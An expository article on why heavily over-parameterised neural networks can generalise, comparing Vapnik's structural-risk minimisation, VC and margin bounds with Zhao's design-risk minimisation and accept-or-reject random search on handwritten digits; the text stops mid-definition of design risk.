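# Why very large networks trained by random search need not overfit: structural-risk and design-risk minimisation

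## Learning from a finite sample, overfitting, and training by random search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of worked examples, such as scanned handwritten digits that people have labelled 0 to 9. The aim is a network that also gives right answers on digits nobody has labelled. Many networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to reproduce every training example exactly. Such networks often predict well on new examples, even though there are good reasons in classical statistics to expect them to predict poorly.

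Two principles give different accounts of how a machine can learn well from a finite sample of data from an unknown source. Structural-risk minimisation, developed by the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, limits the machine's capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns of labels it could fit. Design-risk minimisation, proposed by the physicist Hong Zhao in *General Vector Machine* (2016), favours training settings under which repeated runs on the same data give nearly the same result. Zhao trained networks by randomly changing one parameter at a time and keeping each change that did no harm.

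### True risk and empirical risk

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes learning with three components. A generator produces random inputs x from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor assigns an output y to each input by a fixed but unknown rule, which may involve chance. A learning machine can compute any function f in a given class, with one function for each setting of its parameters. The task is to choose a function from this class using n independent observations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

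Choosing requires a score. A loss function L(y, f(x)) puts a number on the disagreement between the right answer and the machine's answer. For a curve it might be the squared difference; for a label, 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The average loss over everything the source could produce is the true risk:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))]

The average loss over the training examples is the empirical risk:

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

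With the 0-or-1 loss, the true risk is the probability of a mistake on a new case, and the empirical risk is the fraction of training examples that the machine gets wrong. Nobody can compute the true risk because the distribution of cases is unknown, so people lower the empirical risk and hope that the true risk falls too. The difference between the two risks, R(f) − Rₙ(f), is the generalisation gap.

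It is easy to construct a function that has zero empirical risk but predicts new cases badly. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2018), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe one that stores the training examples. If an input matches a stored one, the function returns the stored label; otherwise it returns an arbitrary label. If there are two possible labels and it chooses between them by coin toss, it gets about half of all new cases wrong.

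The law of large numbers prevents this for a function fixed before the examples are drawn. Bottou and colleagues cite Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least 1 − η, the empirical and expected risks of such a function differ by at most √(ln(2/η) / (2n)), where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the bound is about 1.4 percentage points, which is why researchers can trust an accuracy figure from a test set of 10,000 images that were not used in training. The inequality does not cover a function chosen by training, because training searches an enormous class for a function that scores well on the examples already drawn, and with enough candidates some will match the sample by luck.

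In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles fitted polynomials of increasing order to 21 noisy points. They took y = sin(x/3) at x = 0, 1, …, 20 and added to each value a random error between −0.25 and 0.25. Order 2 has too few bends to follow the wave, while order 10 follows it well. An order-20 polynomial has 21 coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass through all of them, errors included. The one they fitted matched the data closely but missed the true curve between the points. The best achievable empirical risk cannot rise as the order goes up, since every lower-order polynomial is also available at the higher order. The true risk, however, fell and then rose. This rise is called overfitting, and it happened because the extra flexibility went into reproducing the random errors.

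### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the expected error into two parts. Imagine collecting many training sets D of the same size from the same source and training afresh on each. At a given input x, the predictions f(x; D) scatter around their own average. The best possible prediction there, in the squared-error sense, is the mean output E[y | x]. Bias is the distance from the average prediction to this best one. Variance is the average squared scatter of the predictions around their own average. Then

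E_D[(f(x; D) − E[y | x])²] = (E_D[f(x; D)] − E[y | x])² + E_D[(f(x; D) − E_D[f(x; D)])²]

or squared bias plus variance. The derivation takes one line: add and subtract the average prediction inside the square on the left, and the cross term vanishes because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

A machine that always returns the same curve has no variance, and its bias depends on how far that curve is from the true function. If a machine instead fits a curve through every data point, it has no bias at those points, but its output there includes the full noise of each observation. In the sine example the noise has a variance of 0.25²/3, or about 0.021, so an exact fit has that variance at every data point, and its swings between the points add further error.

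This variance is measured across different training sets, whereas Zhao's design risk is the spread between runs on the same training set. The two need not rise or fall together.

A network with a single hidden neuron can compute few functions, so Geman and colleagues expected it to be biased. Adding neurons reduces the bias until the network can fit every training point, but risks high variance. If bias falls and variance rises as the model grows, test error follows a U-shaped curve, and the best model is at the bottom. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) describes this curve as a fundamental tenet of learning from data, built into classical formulas that choose a model by weighing training error against complexity. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard textbook's corollary that a model that makes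 no mistakes on its training examples has overfitted and will usually predict new cases poorly.

The split of error into bias and variance is an identity, so it always holds. The U-shaped curve of test error is an expectation about how the two terms change with model size, and the identity does not imply that variance keeps growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point to explain how test error can fall again far beyond the size at which a model first fits its data.

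Early evidence for the U-shaped curve in neural networks was mixed. Geman and colleagues found the expected trade-off on artificial data but more complicated results on handwritten numerals. Caruana and colleagues fitted networks to the same 21 noisy sine points, and networks with 7 and 151 weights both did well, although the larger had seven times as many weights as there were points. They also trained networks with up to 800 hidden neurons on seven larger problems, stopping training early. Oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three of these problems, and not by much.

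The 151-weight network evidently left much of the noise unfitted, because a smooth curve that stays close to the sine cannot also pass through points scattered up to 0.25 away from it. These results therefore do not settle what happens when a large network fits every training point exactly, which is a harder question.

### A network with 2.4 million parameters

The main network in Zhao's digit experiments has one hidden layer. Its input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant (the neuron's bias, which is unrelated to statistical bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Each of the ten output neurons, one per digit, takes a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' results. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron has the largest output.

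A network with d inputs, H hidden neurons, K outputs and a bias on every neuron has (d + 1)·H + (H + 1)·K parameters. A 784-3000-10 network has 785 × 3,000 = 2,355,000 parameters in the hidden layer and 3,001 × 10 = 30,010 in the output layer, or 2,385,010 in total.

Whether that is a lot of parameters depends on the amount of training data. Belkin and colleagues argue that a network needs roughly one parameter per training example per output to fit the data exactly, and they observed the threshold near that point in their own networks. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With ten outputs, fitting the full training set should take about 600,000 parameters, a quarter of what this network has. Most of Zhao's digit experiments used only the first 1% of the training images. The threshold for those 600 images is about 6,000 parameters,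 and the network has about 400 times as many.

*A General Theory for Training Learning Machine* (Zhao, 2017) uses a slightly different parameter set. Each hidden neuron has an extra coefficient that stretches or squeezes its nonlinear curve, the output neurons have no biases, and the output weights stay fixed at random values of +1 or −1. That leaves 2,358,000 hidden-layer parameters to adjust.

### Gradient descent and accept-or-reject search

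Almost everyone trains networks by some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule, computes all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network. Stochastic gradient descent then repeats a single rule:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ ∇Lᵢ(wₖ)

Here wₖ is the full list of parameters after k − 1 updates, i is a training example picked at random, ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and αₖ is the step size. Each step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that example.

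Accept-or-reject search uses no slopes. In Zhao's 2017 version it goes as follows.

1. Set each output weight to +1 or −1 at random and leave it there. Give every hidden-layer parameter a random value within its allowed range.
2. Run all the training examples through the network once. Store the weighted sum at each neuron for each example, and compute the training loss.
3. Pick one hidden-layer parameter at random and propose a new value within its range.
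4. Work out the new loss. A change of ε in the weight from input j to hidden neuron i shifts that neuron's stored sum by ε times the example's j-th input. Only that neuron's result changes, and each output shifts by plus or minus the difference.
5. If the loss has not risen, keep the new value and update the stored sums. Otherwise restore the old value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss drops below a chosen threshold or the time runs out.

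The stored sums make this practical. With all 60,000 images, a full pass through the 784-3000-10 network takes about 143 billion multiply-and-add operations, while one trial takes about 660,000. This comparison favours the trial, because a trial changes at most one parameter and a gradient step changes them all. Trying every hidden-layer parameter once takes about as much computation as eleven full passes.

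The allowed ranges matter as much as the rule. They belong to what Zhao calls the control parameters, the settings that design-risk minimisation chooses between. *Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same scheme with a single hard limit. The search keeps a change only if the loss does not rise and the weight stays below a preset size. On a five-layer network, the search took about 2.5 hours, compared with 23 minutes for backpropagation, and reached almost the same test accuracy.

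For small steps, random search behaves like gradient descent with added noise. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022), in *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, studied a version that perturbs all the parameters at once. About half of all tiny random changes increase the loss, and rejecting them leaves an average move straight down the gradient, plus a lot of random motion. By their formula, the random part of a typical step in a network of 13,002 parameters is about 200 times as long as the downhill part. Even so, the search reached about 95% test accuracy on MNIST with a network of that size, while plain gradient descent reached about 96%, and did so sooner. For networks with tens of millions of parameters, they found gradient methods considerably faster.

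The same reasoning gives a different drift for Zhao's rule, which changes one parameter at a time. For tiny steps, each parameter moves downhill at a rate that depends on the sign of its slope but not on its steepness. So even the methods closest to gradient descent may reach different solutions when many are available.

### Many exact fits, most of them possibly bad

Requiring particular values of ten outputs on 600 images puts 6,000 conditions on about 2.4 million parameters, so an enormous number of parameter settings meet them all. Some of these settings compute the same function, since swapping two hidden neurons together with all their weights has no effect on the output. Others can give very different results on new images. By the counting rule of Belkin and colleagues, a network this size should have room to fit 70,000 images. Someone could therefore train it to fit all 60,000 MNIST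 training images with their correct labels and the 10,000 test images with wrong labels. The resulting network would have zero empirical risk on the real training set and would misclassify every test image.

Zhao's networks were far from such a solution. In the 2017 experiments, Zhao trained 500 networks of size 784-3000-10 on the 600 images, each from its own random start, with a stopping threshold strict enough that every training image was classified correctly. At the best settings they averaged 90.1% on the 10,000 test images, where guessing would give 10%. Networks with 1,000 hidden neurons did slightly worse, averaging 89.3%. Zhao chose the settings partly by test accuracy, which raises the figures slightly but cannot explain the gap between 10% and 90%.

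The accept-or-reject rule compares losses only on the 600 training images. It would keep a change that ruined the network's performance on all other digit images, as long as the training loss did not rise. Yet repeated runs from different random starts ended at nearly the same good accuracy.

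## The theory of structural-risk minimisation

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained network, because training uses the examples to choose the function. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out how much extra margin of error a guarantee needs if it is to hold for every function in a class at once, and so for whichever one training finds. This margin depends on the capacity of the class. Structural-risk minimisation (SRM) adds the margin to the training error and picks the class with the lowest total.

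### From one function to many

Hoeffding's inequality has a one-sided form, which limits the chance that a function does much better on the sample than on the source. For one function f, fixed in advance, and n examples,

P(R(f) − Rₙ(f) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Now let training choose among N functions. The chance that at least one of them has a gap above ε is at most the sum of the N separate chances, N·exp(−2nε²). This step, the union bound, works however the functions relate to one another. Set the sum equal to a failure probability η and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in the class satisfies

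R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((ln N + ln(1/η)) / (2n))

The guarantee covers every function the search could return, so this formula does not depend on the search method. It applies equally to gradient descent, accept-or-reject search and a lucky guess.

The added term depends on N only through its logarithm, so choosing from a moderate number of functions increases it only a little. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the term is 1.2 percentage points for a single function, 2.9 points for a million functions and 18.7 points for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions.

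A neural network can represent far more functions than that. Zhao's 784-3000-10 network, stored at 32 bits per parameter, has about 2 to the power of 76 million possible settings. Even with all 60,000 MNIST training images, the added term is about 21, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful guarantee needs a better measure of the range of functions than the number of settings.

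### Shattering and the VC dimension

If the parameters are real numbers, N is infinite and the formula above fails. Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted labellings instead of functions. A function's training error depends only on the labels it gives to the n training examples, and with two possible labels there are at most 2ⁿ ways to label them.

The true risk depends on cases outside the training sample, so the proof replaces it with the error on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. If a function's true risk is far above its training error, the function will probably make many more errors on the second sample than on the first. For any one labelling of the combined 2n points, a random split into two halves rarely puts far more errors in one half than in the other. The union bound then needs to cover only the labellings that the class can produce on those 2n points.

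The growth function of a class gives, for each m, the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on m points. The class shatters a set of m points if it can produce all 2ᵐ labellings of them. The VC dimension of the class, written h, is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size.

A straight line in a plane labels everything on one side + and everything on the other side −. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them. A line can leave all three corners on the same side or cut off any one corner, and each of these four arrangements gives two labellings because the signs can be swapped. Lines cannot produce every labelling of four points, wherever the points are placed. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three.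 If the four form a quadrilateral, no line puts the two ends of one diagonal on one side and the two ends of the other diagonal on the other. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is therefore 3. Lines cannot give the middle of three points in a row a different label from its neighbours, but a VC dimension of 3 requires only one set of three points that can be shattered. With d inputs, the VC dimension of flat boundaries is d + 1.

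This definition is useful because of a property of the growth function that Vapnik (1999) describes in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*. Either the class can produce all 2ᵐ labellings for every m, or the number of labellings is at most (em/h)ʰ once m exceeds h. For lines and 100 points, that is at most about 744,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) possible labellings. The logarithm of the growth function rises in proportion to m up to the VC dimension, where no guarantee is possible, but only as h ln m beyond it, so enough data can make a guarantee possible.

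For flat boundaries the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this is not so in general. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives an example with one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension. The function labels x with the sign of sin(αx). If the points are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, any choice of labels can be produced by setting α/π to 1 plus the sum of 10ⁱ over every point 10⁻ⁱ that should get a minus. For example, α = 11π labels 0.1 as − and 0.01 as +, because sin(1.1π) is negative and sin(0.11π) is positive. The decimal digits of α/π store the labels, and there can be as many digits as there are points.

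### The bound and its numbers

On 2n points, the logarithm of the growth function is at most h(ln(2n/h) + 1). Putting this in place of ln N, with the constants that the two-sample argument brings in, gives the bound that Burges quotes from Vapnik's work. With probability at least 1 − η, every function f in a class of VC dimension h satisfies

R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / n)

The formula applies to the 0-or-1 loss with two labels. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik writes ln η instead of ln(η/4), which makes no practical difference at the sample sizes considered here. The unknown distribution of cases does not appear in the bound, but it must be the same for training and new cases, and all the examples must be drawn independently.

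For n = 10,000 and η = 0.05 the added term has these values:

| VC dimension h | Added term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,700 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.30 |

With 10,000 examples, the bound is vacuous once h reaches about 3,700, or 0.37 times the sample size, even for a machine with no training errors. It is still loose at much smaller values of h. At h = 1,000, reducing the added term to 0.05 takes about 4 million examples, or 4,000 for each unit of VC dimension.

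Some of this looseness comes from treating all error rates alike. A frequency estimated from a sample varies most when the true probability is near one half, and a good classifier's error rate is far below that. Vapnik also gives a bound for small error rates. If the machine makes no training errors, the added term in this bound is proportional to the square of the one above, so it shrinks roughly as h/n rather than √(h/n). This helps when h is a small fraction of n, but not when the two are of similar size.

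### Choosing among nested classes

Training can reduce the first term of the bound but not the second, which depends on the function class. SRM therefore varies the class as well.

1. Before seeing the data, arrange the functions into nested classes S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ S₃ and so on, with growing VC dimensions h₁ < h₂ < h₃.
2. In each class, find the function with the lowest training error.
3. Add to each training error the added term for its class. Vapnik calls the sum the guaranteed risk.
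4. Keep the function with the lowest sum.

Suppose that 10,000 examples give these results for three nested classes (the training errors are invented):

| Class | VC dimension | Training error | Added term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 10 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| S₂ | 100 | 8% | 25% | 33% |
| S₃ | 1,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% |

SRM chooses the function from S₂, although a function in S₃ fits every example. The guarantee of 33% is poor, but it is the best available from these three classes without further knowledge.

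Choosing among several classes needs another union bound. Lecture notes from the University of Washington split the failure probability so that class number i gets η/(i(i + 1)), and these shares add up to at most η, however many classes there are. This loosens the bound only slightly. For the tenth class, it adds ln 110, or about 4.7, to the numerator inside the square root, which is already 634 for a class of VC dimension 100.

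Vapnik's 1999 overview gives a theorem that SRM converges to the best possible risk as the sample grows, whatever the distribution, provided that each class has finite VC dimension and that together the classes can approximate every function under consideration.

The theory leaves the choice of nested classes open. In the earlier paper, Vapnik proposes three structures for neural networks. One orders networks by the number of hidden neurons, since a larger network can imitate a smaller one by setting the extra output weights to zero. Another fixes the architecture and limits the total size of the weights, ‖w‖ ≤ C, for increasing values of C. In practice this amounts to weight decay, a common training method that adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖² to the loss. The third smooths the inputs by varying amounts before the network receives them. Zhao's limits on the ranges of weights and biases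 also give nested classes, since a wide range contains every narrower one.

Vapnik reports results for the last two structures on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test images. A five-layer network trained only to minimise empirical risk misclassified 5.1% of the test images. The same architecture misclassified 4.1% with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothed inputs. People misclassified about 2.5%. Weight decay and smoothing each reduced the errors by about 20 images, which is some evidence that limiting capacity helped, but their results differed by only three images. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues, 1991) took a similar approach to linear classifiers of handwritten digits, controlling capacity through the input space, the structure of the classifier and the learning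 algorithm together.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

Ordering networks by size requires knowing their VC dimensions. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if positive and 0 otherwise. They showed that the largest possible VC dimension for W parameters and L layers lies between W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W, up to constant factors. For networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, earlier researchers showed that it grows as W log W whatever the depth.

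So the VC dimension of a network can exceed its number of parameters. The proof for ReLU networks uses the same trick as the sine example, writing the desired labels into the binary digits of a set of weights. The first layer selects one weight based on the input, and the later layers extract its digits block by block until they reach the label for that input. In the simplest version, about m + n parameters are enough to shatter m × n points. Each extra layer can extract more digits, which is why depth raises the VC dimension. The VC dimension depends on every function in the class, including those like these that we don't expect ordinary training to find.

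In Zhao's network, the output for a single digit separates only two labels and depends on 2,358,001 parameters. If the VC dimension is about equal to this number, ignoring the factors for depth and the logarithm, the added term falls below 1 only with more than about 6.3 million training images, roughly a hundred times as many as MNIST has. It reaches 0.05 at about 9.4 billion images.

Over-parameterisation alone leads to the same result, without any theorem about networks. If a class can fit every possible labelling of the n training inputs, it shatters them, so its VC dimension h is at least n. At h = n, the expression under the square root is at least 1 + ln 2, so the added term is at least 1.30 whatever the sample size. The bound is therefore vacuous for any such class. More data does not change this if the network grows with the data.

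### Ordering by margin

The support vector machine, a classifier that came out of Vapnik's theory in the 1990s, orders its nested sets of boundaries by margin rather than size. It maps each input to a long list of features and separates the two labels with a flat boundary in feature space. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the machine takes the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the nearest examples on either side of the boundary.

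Requiring a wide margin reduces capacity. If all the data lie in a ball of diameter D, and the boundary must leave a strip of width M, the VC dimension is at most D²/M² (rounded up) plus 1. To shatter a set of points, the boundary must be able to separate them across the strip in every combination, and the ball has room for only a limited number of points that far apart. In a plane with D = 2, boundaries with margins up to 1.5 can shatter three points, those with margins between 1.5 and 2 can shatter two, and those with wider margins only one.

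The number of features does not appear in D²/M². Vapnik's overview gives the example of polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs, which need about a billion features. Flat boundaries in that space have a VC dimension of about a billion if no margin is required, but at most 101 if the ball is ten times as wide as the margin.

Burges notes that this result strictly applies only to a modified classifier that, unlike a support vector machine, does not count points inside the strip or outside the ball as errors. The original argument is also flawed because SRM requires nested classes chosen before the data arrive, but the ball and the margin depend on the data. *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998) extended SRM to classes chosen in response to the data. Burges wrote that bounds of this type were much looser than the already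 very loose VC bound, and concluded that SRM alone did not rigorously explain why support vector machines predict well.

In the tutorial, Burges tested whether the bound is still useful as a guide by training support vector machines to recognise single digits from 10,000 images and testing them on 60,000. He had one setting left to choose, the width of the function that compares two images. At the best width the VC bound was roughly 100 times the measured test error, but the two curves had their minima close together. For digits 2 to 9, the square of the width that minimised the bound was within a factor of two of the square of the width that minimised test error. The result for digit 1 was inconclusive. Another bound, based on the number of training examples that touch the margin, was much tighter but had no minimum in the range tested, so it could not guide the choice. The VC bound was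 therefore good for ranking settings, though too loose to be useful as a guarantee. This was one experiment on one kind of data, and no theorem implies that the minimum of a loose bound will be near the minimum of the test error.

### The size of the weights

*The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) recounts that older theory suggested the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. In practice, networks often did well with far fewer examples. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…* (Bartlett) offers an explanation similar to the one based on the margin.

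A network trained to choose between two classes has a real-valued output, which training pushes towards +1 or −1. If the average squared error is small, the output has the right sign and is some distance from zero on most training examples. For example, if the average squared error is 0.01, the output can have the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5 on at most 4% of the training examples.

Bartlett uses a version of the VC dimension that takes this distance into account, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ. To count as shattered at this scale, a set of points must have a reference value for each point such that functions in the class can go above or below every reference value by at least γ, in all combinations. A function that wiggles by tiny amounts can shatter many points in the ordinary sense and few at scale γ. Bartlett's theorem bounds the true error by the fraction of training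 examples with the wrong sign or an output below γ, plus a term that depends on the fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ/16:

√((2/n) · (d · ln(50en/d) · log₂(1250n) + ln(4/η)))

For networks of sigmoid units, whose output flattens out for large inputs, d depends on the size of the weights. If A is the largest total weight magnitude entering any one unit, the added term for a network with L layers and k inputs is proportional to A raised to the power L(L + 1)/2, multiplied by √((ln k)/n), ignoring smaller factors. This term does not depend on the number of hidden neurons, so the layers can be any width. A two-layer network of unlimited width can have infinite VC dimension but a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. Small weights limit the fat-shattering dimension because they keep each unit on the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so the whole network behaves much like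 a linear one.

The result supports weight decay and early stopping, both of which tend to keep weights small. Its bound is numerically no better than the VC bound. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the added term reaches 1 when d is about 19. Depth also loosens the bound. Doubling A multiplies the added term by 8 in a two-layer network and by 32,768 in a five-layer one. The theorem shows that a guarantee need not get worse as a network gets wider, but the size of a particular network's weights still has to be checked, because adding neurons often raises the total weight entering the next layer.

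### Weighting functions by prior probability

Nested classes give every function in a class the same added term. A finer version gives each function its own. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, states it for a countable class, meaning one whose functions form a list, possibly an endless one. Assign each function f a prior probability P(f) before seeing the data, with a total of at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, every f on the list satisfies

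R(f) ≤ Rₙ(f) + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/η)) / (2n))

The proof gives each function f a share η·P(f) of the failure probability η and applies Hoeffding's inequality to f with that share. The shares add up to at most η, so by the union bound the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most η. If P gives each of N functions probability 1/N, the formula is the same as the earlier one for N functions.

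The inequality holds even if the prior describes the source of the data poorly, although the bound will be large if the functions with high prior probability all fit badly. The only requirement is that nobody adjusts the prior after seeing the training examples. McAllester reads the formula as a broad form of SRM because it trades fit against complexity, and notes that Barron gave a very similar result in 1991. The nested version of SRM is similar, since functions that seem likely beforehand belong in the early classes.

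Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses this formula to dispute the idea that large networks need a new theory of generalisation. The VC dimension depends on everything the class can do, so enlarging the class never improves the bound. With a prior, any number of strange functions can be added at tiny probabilities with little effect on the bound for the simple ones. Wilson's example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient. It can pass through arbitrary points, but if the data lie on a straight line, the penalised fit is a straight line. Wilson calls a preference for some functions over others a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on the class.

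One general-purpose prior is based on description length. It encodes every function as a string of bits and halves a function's probability for each extra bit, with a small correction for marking where the string ends. Then ln(1/P(f)) is about 0.69 times the length in bits. With 10,000 examples, the added term is 0.06 for a 100-bit description, 0.19 for 1,000 bits and 0.59 for 10,000 bits. It stays below 1 if the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. At 32 bits per parameter, that would allow only about 900 parameters for 10,000 examples, so the bound is useful for a large network only if the network has a much shorter description. Researchers have found short enough descriptions for some trained networks, including language models.

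The formula does not work for continuous parameters, because a smooth prior gives each exact setting a probability of zero. McAllester's main theorem instead bounds the average error of functions drawn at random from a region of settings. The penalty in this bound depends on how far the distribution over that region departs from the prior.

### What a large bound leaves open

All these inequalities are upper bounds on the true risk, so a small bound guarantees a low risk, but the risk can be low or high when the bound is large. Burges points out that a machine from a class with higher VC dimension can perform better than one with the same training error from a class with lower VC dimension.

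Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. It makes no training errors (as long as no two identical inputs have different labels), its VC dimension is infinite, and it often predicts well. The memorising function from the previous section also makes no training errors and can fit any labels, but it does no better than chance on new inputs. The VC bound gives no useful guarantee for either. The two differ in how they label inputs between the stored ones, and the nearest-neighbour rule often works on real images because nearby images usually have the same label.

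Even when a VC bound is vacuous, it reflects a real limit, since a class of high VC dimension will do badly on some sources of data. Bartlett notes that, for methods that use the sample only through the proportion of misclassified examples, there are distributions for which nobody can improve the added term by more than logarithmic factors. In the 1999 overview, Vapnik shows that the theory has to consider such bad cases, because minimising the empirical risk converges to the best risk in a class only if the empirical risk converges to the true risk for the worst function in the class. Neither result determines how well a particular trained network will do on a particular source, such as handwritten digits.

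Some later work computes the penalty from the sample. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* repeats the criticism that led to this change, that bounds valid for all distributions can be too conservative for a specific one. Koltchinskii's *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* proposed a penalty based on how well the class can match random labels on the training inputs. This penalty is generally smaller than the VC penalty, but it is as large as possible for a class that can match any labels on those inputs, so it does not help an over-parameterised network unless something else narrows the class. Later theorems show that for some interpolating machines no uniform bound of this kind can work, even after narrowing the class to the functions that training finds.

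SRM with networks ordered by parameter count would thus favour a small network for Zhao's 600 images. Yet the networks with 3,000 hidden neurons did slightly better than those with 1,000, and other researchers have seen test error fall again as networks grow far past the size that fits the data. Zhao's results show that parameter count was the wrong way to order these networks. The VC bound is above 1 for both sizes, so the results don't contradict it. Margin, weight size or description length might give a better ordering.

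## The argument for design-risk minimisation

Zhao's method orders networks by limits on the size of their weights instead of by parameter count. SRM would choose among such limits by calculating a capacity penalty for each. Zhao instead trains many networks under each set of limits and prefers the set whose networks differ least, claiming that networks that agree with one another are usually close to the truth.

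### Two kinds of prior knowledge

A finite set of examples does not determine the answers on new inputs, so every learning method must rely on something besides the examples. Zhao calls this prior knowledge, and distinguishes knowledge that holds for all problems from knowledge specific to the problem at hand.

The common knowledge has two parts. The first is that objects with similar features usually belong to the same class and natural curves are usually smooth, so a machine should not react strongly to a small change in its input. The second is that machines trained on the same data in the same way should give nearly the same outputs. In the 2016 paper, Zhao compares the spread in their outputs to the error bar on an experimental measurement, and argues that a method with a large spread is unreliable.

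Problem-dependent knowledge is more specific, such as the fact that a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after a small shift or rotation. It can also guide the choice of activation function, the nonlinear response of a hidden neuron. In a medical record, a low reading may point to health and a high one to disease, so Zhao recommends a function that rises steadily, such as tanh. A pixel can be brighter or darker than usual, and for images Zhao prefers the bell-shaped Gaussian e^(−z²).

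Design-risk minimisation (DRM) is a way to use the common knowledge. Zhao expects it to work best when new cases resemble random variations of the training examples. Handwritten digits vary in more restricted ways, so a machine trained to ignore every possible random change may lose accuracy on the changes that actually occur.

### How parameter ranges limit sensitivity

In Zhao's network, hidden neuron i computes

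f(βᵢhᵢ), where hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ

Here xⱼ is an input, wᵢⱼ a weight, bᵢ the bias and βᵢ the stretching coefficient. The output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1. The control parameters are the limits c_β, c_w and c_b on the sizes of the stretching coefficients, weights and biases, together with the number of hidden neurons and, for classification, a margin d.

To see what the limits do, differentiate the neuron's result with respect to inputs j and k. By the chain rule, each differentiation brings out a factor of βᵢ and one weight:

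∂²f(βᵢhᵢ)/∂xⱼ∂xₖ = βᵢ² wᵢⱼ wᵢₖ f″(βᵢhᵢ)

For the Gaussian, f″ lies between −2 and 0.9, and for tanh between −0.8 and 0.8. A Gaussian neuron's second derivatives therefore cannot exceed 2c_β²c_w² in magnitude, and halving c_β cuts this limit to a quarter. Zhao's digit networks used c_w = 1 and a best c_β of about 0.005, which gives a limit of 0.00005 per neuron. Each output sums the hidden neurons, so with 3,000 of them its second derivatives cannot exceed 0.15 in magnitude.

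Zhao limits the ranges because controlling the network's sensitivity directly would take too much computation. For the 784-3000-10 network, the sum over second derivatives has 10 × 784² × 3,000 terms, or about 18 billion, for every input. The 2016 paper calls the average size of these derivatives the "structural risk", a different meaning from Vapnik's.

Second derivatives measure how sharply a function bends, but the response to a very small input change depends mainly on the function's slope. A steep straight line is very sensitive even though its second derivative is zero. The same ranges also limit the slope, because a neuron's first derivative is βᵢwᵢⱼf′(βᵢhᵢ), whose magnitude cannot exceed c_βc_w for tanh or 0.86c_βc_w for the Gaussian. The ranges therefore limit sensitivity, although the second derivative is an incomplete measure of it.

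Random biases put the tanh neurons at different points of their curves. Without biases, the network would have no curvature at the zero input, regardless of the other limits, because f″(0) = 0 for tanh.

For classification, Zhao requires the output for the right class to be at least d and every other output to be at most −d. A changed image keeps its correct label as long as no output moves by d or more, so a wider margin and tighter ranges both make the machine more robust. Because the output weights stay at ±1, the search cannot widen the margin by scaling up the output layer.

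### The procedure and the design risk

For fitting a curve, Zhao's procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a set of control parameters.
2. Train n machines on the same data, each from its own random start, with the accept-or-reject rule, until the training loss of each falls below a fixed threshold.
3. Calculate the spread of their outputs, which is the design risk.
4. Repeat for other control parameters and keep the set with the smallest design risk.

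Write Πᵢ for the function that machine i computes and Π̄ for the average of all n functions. The design risk is

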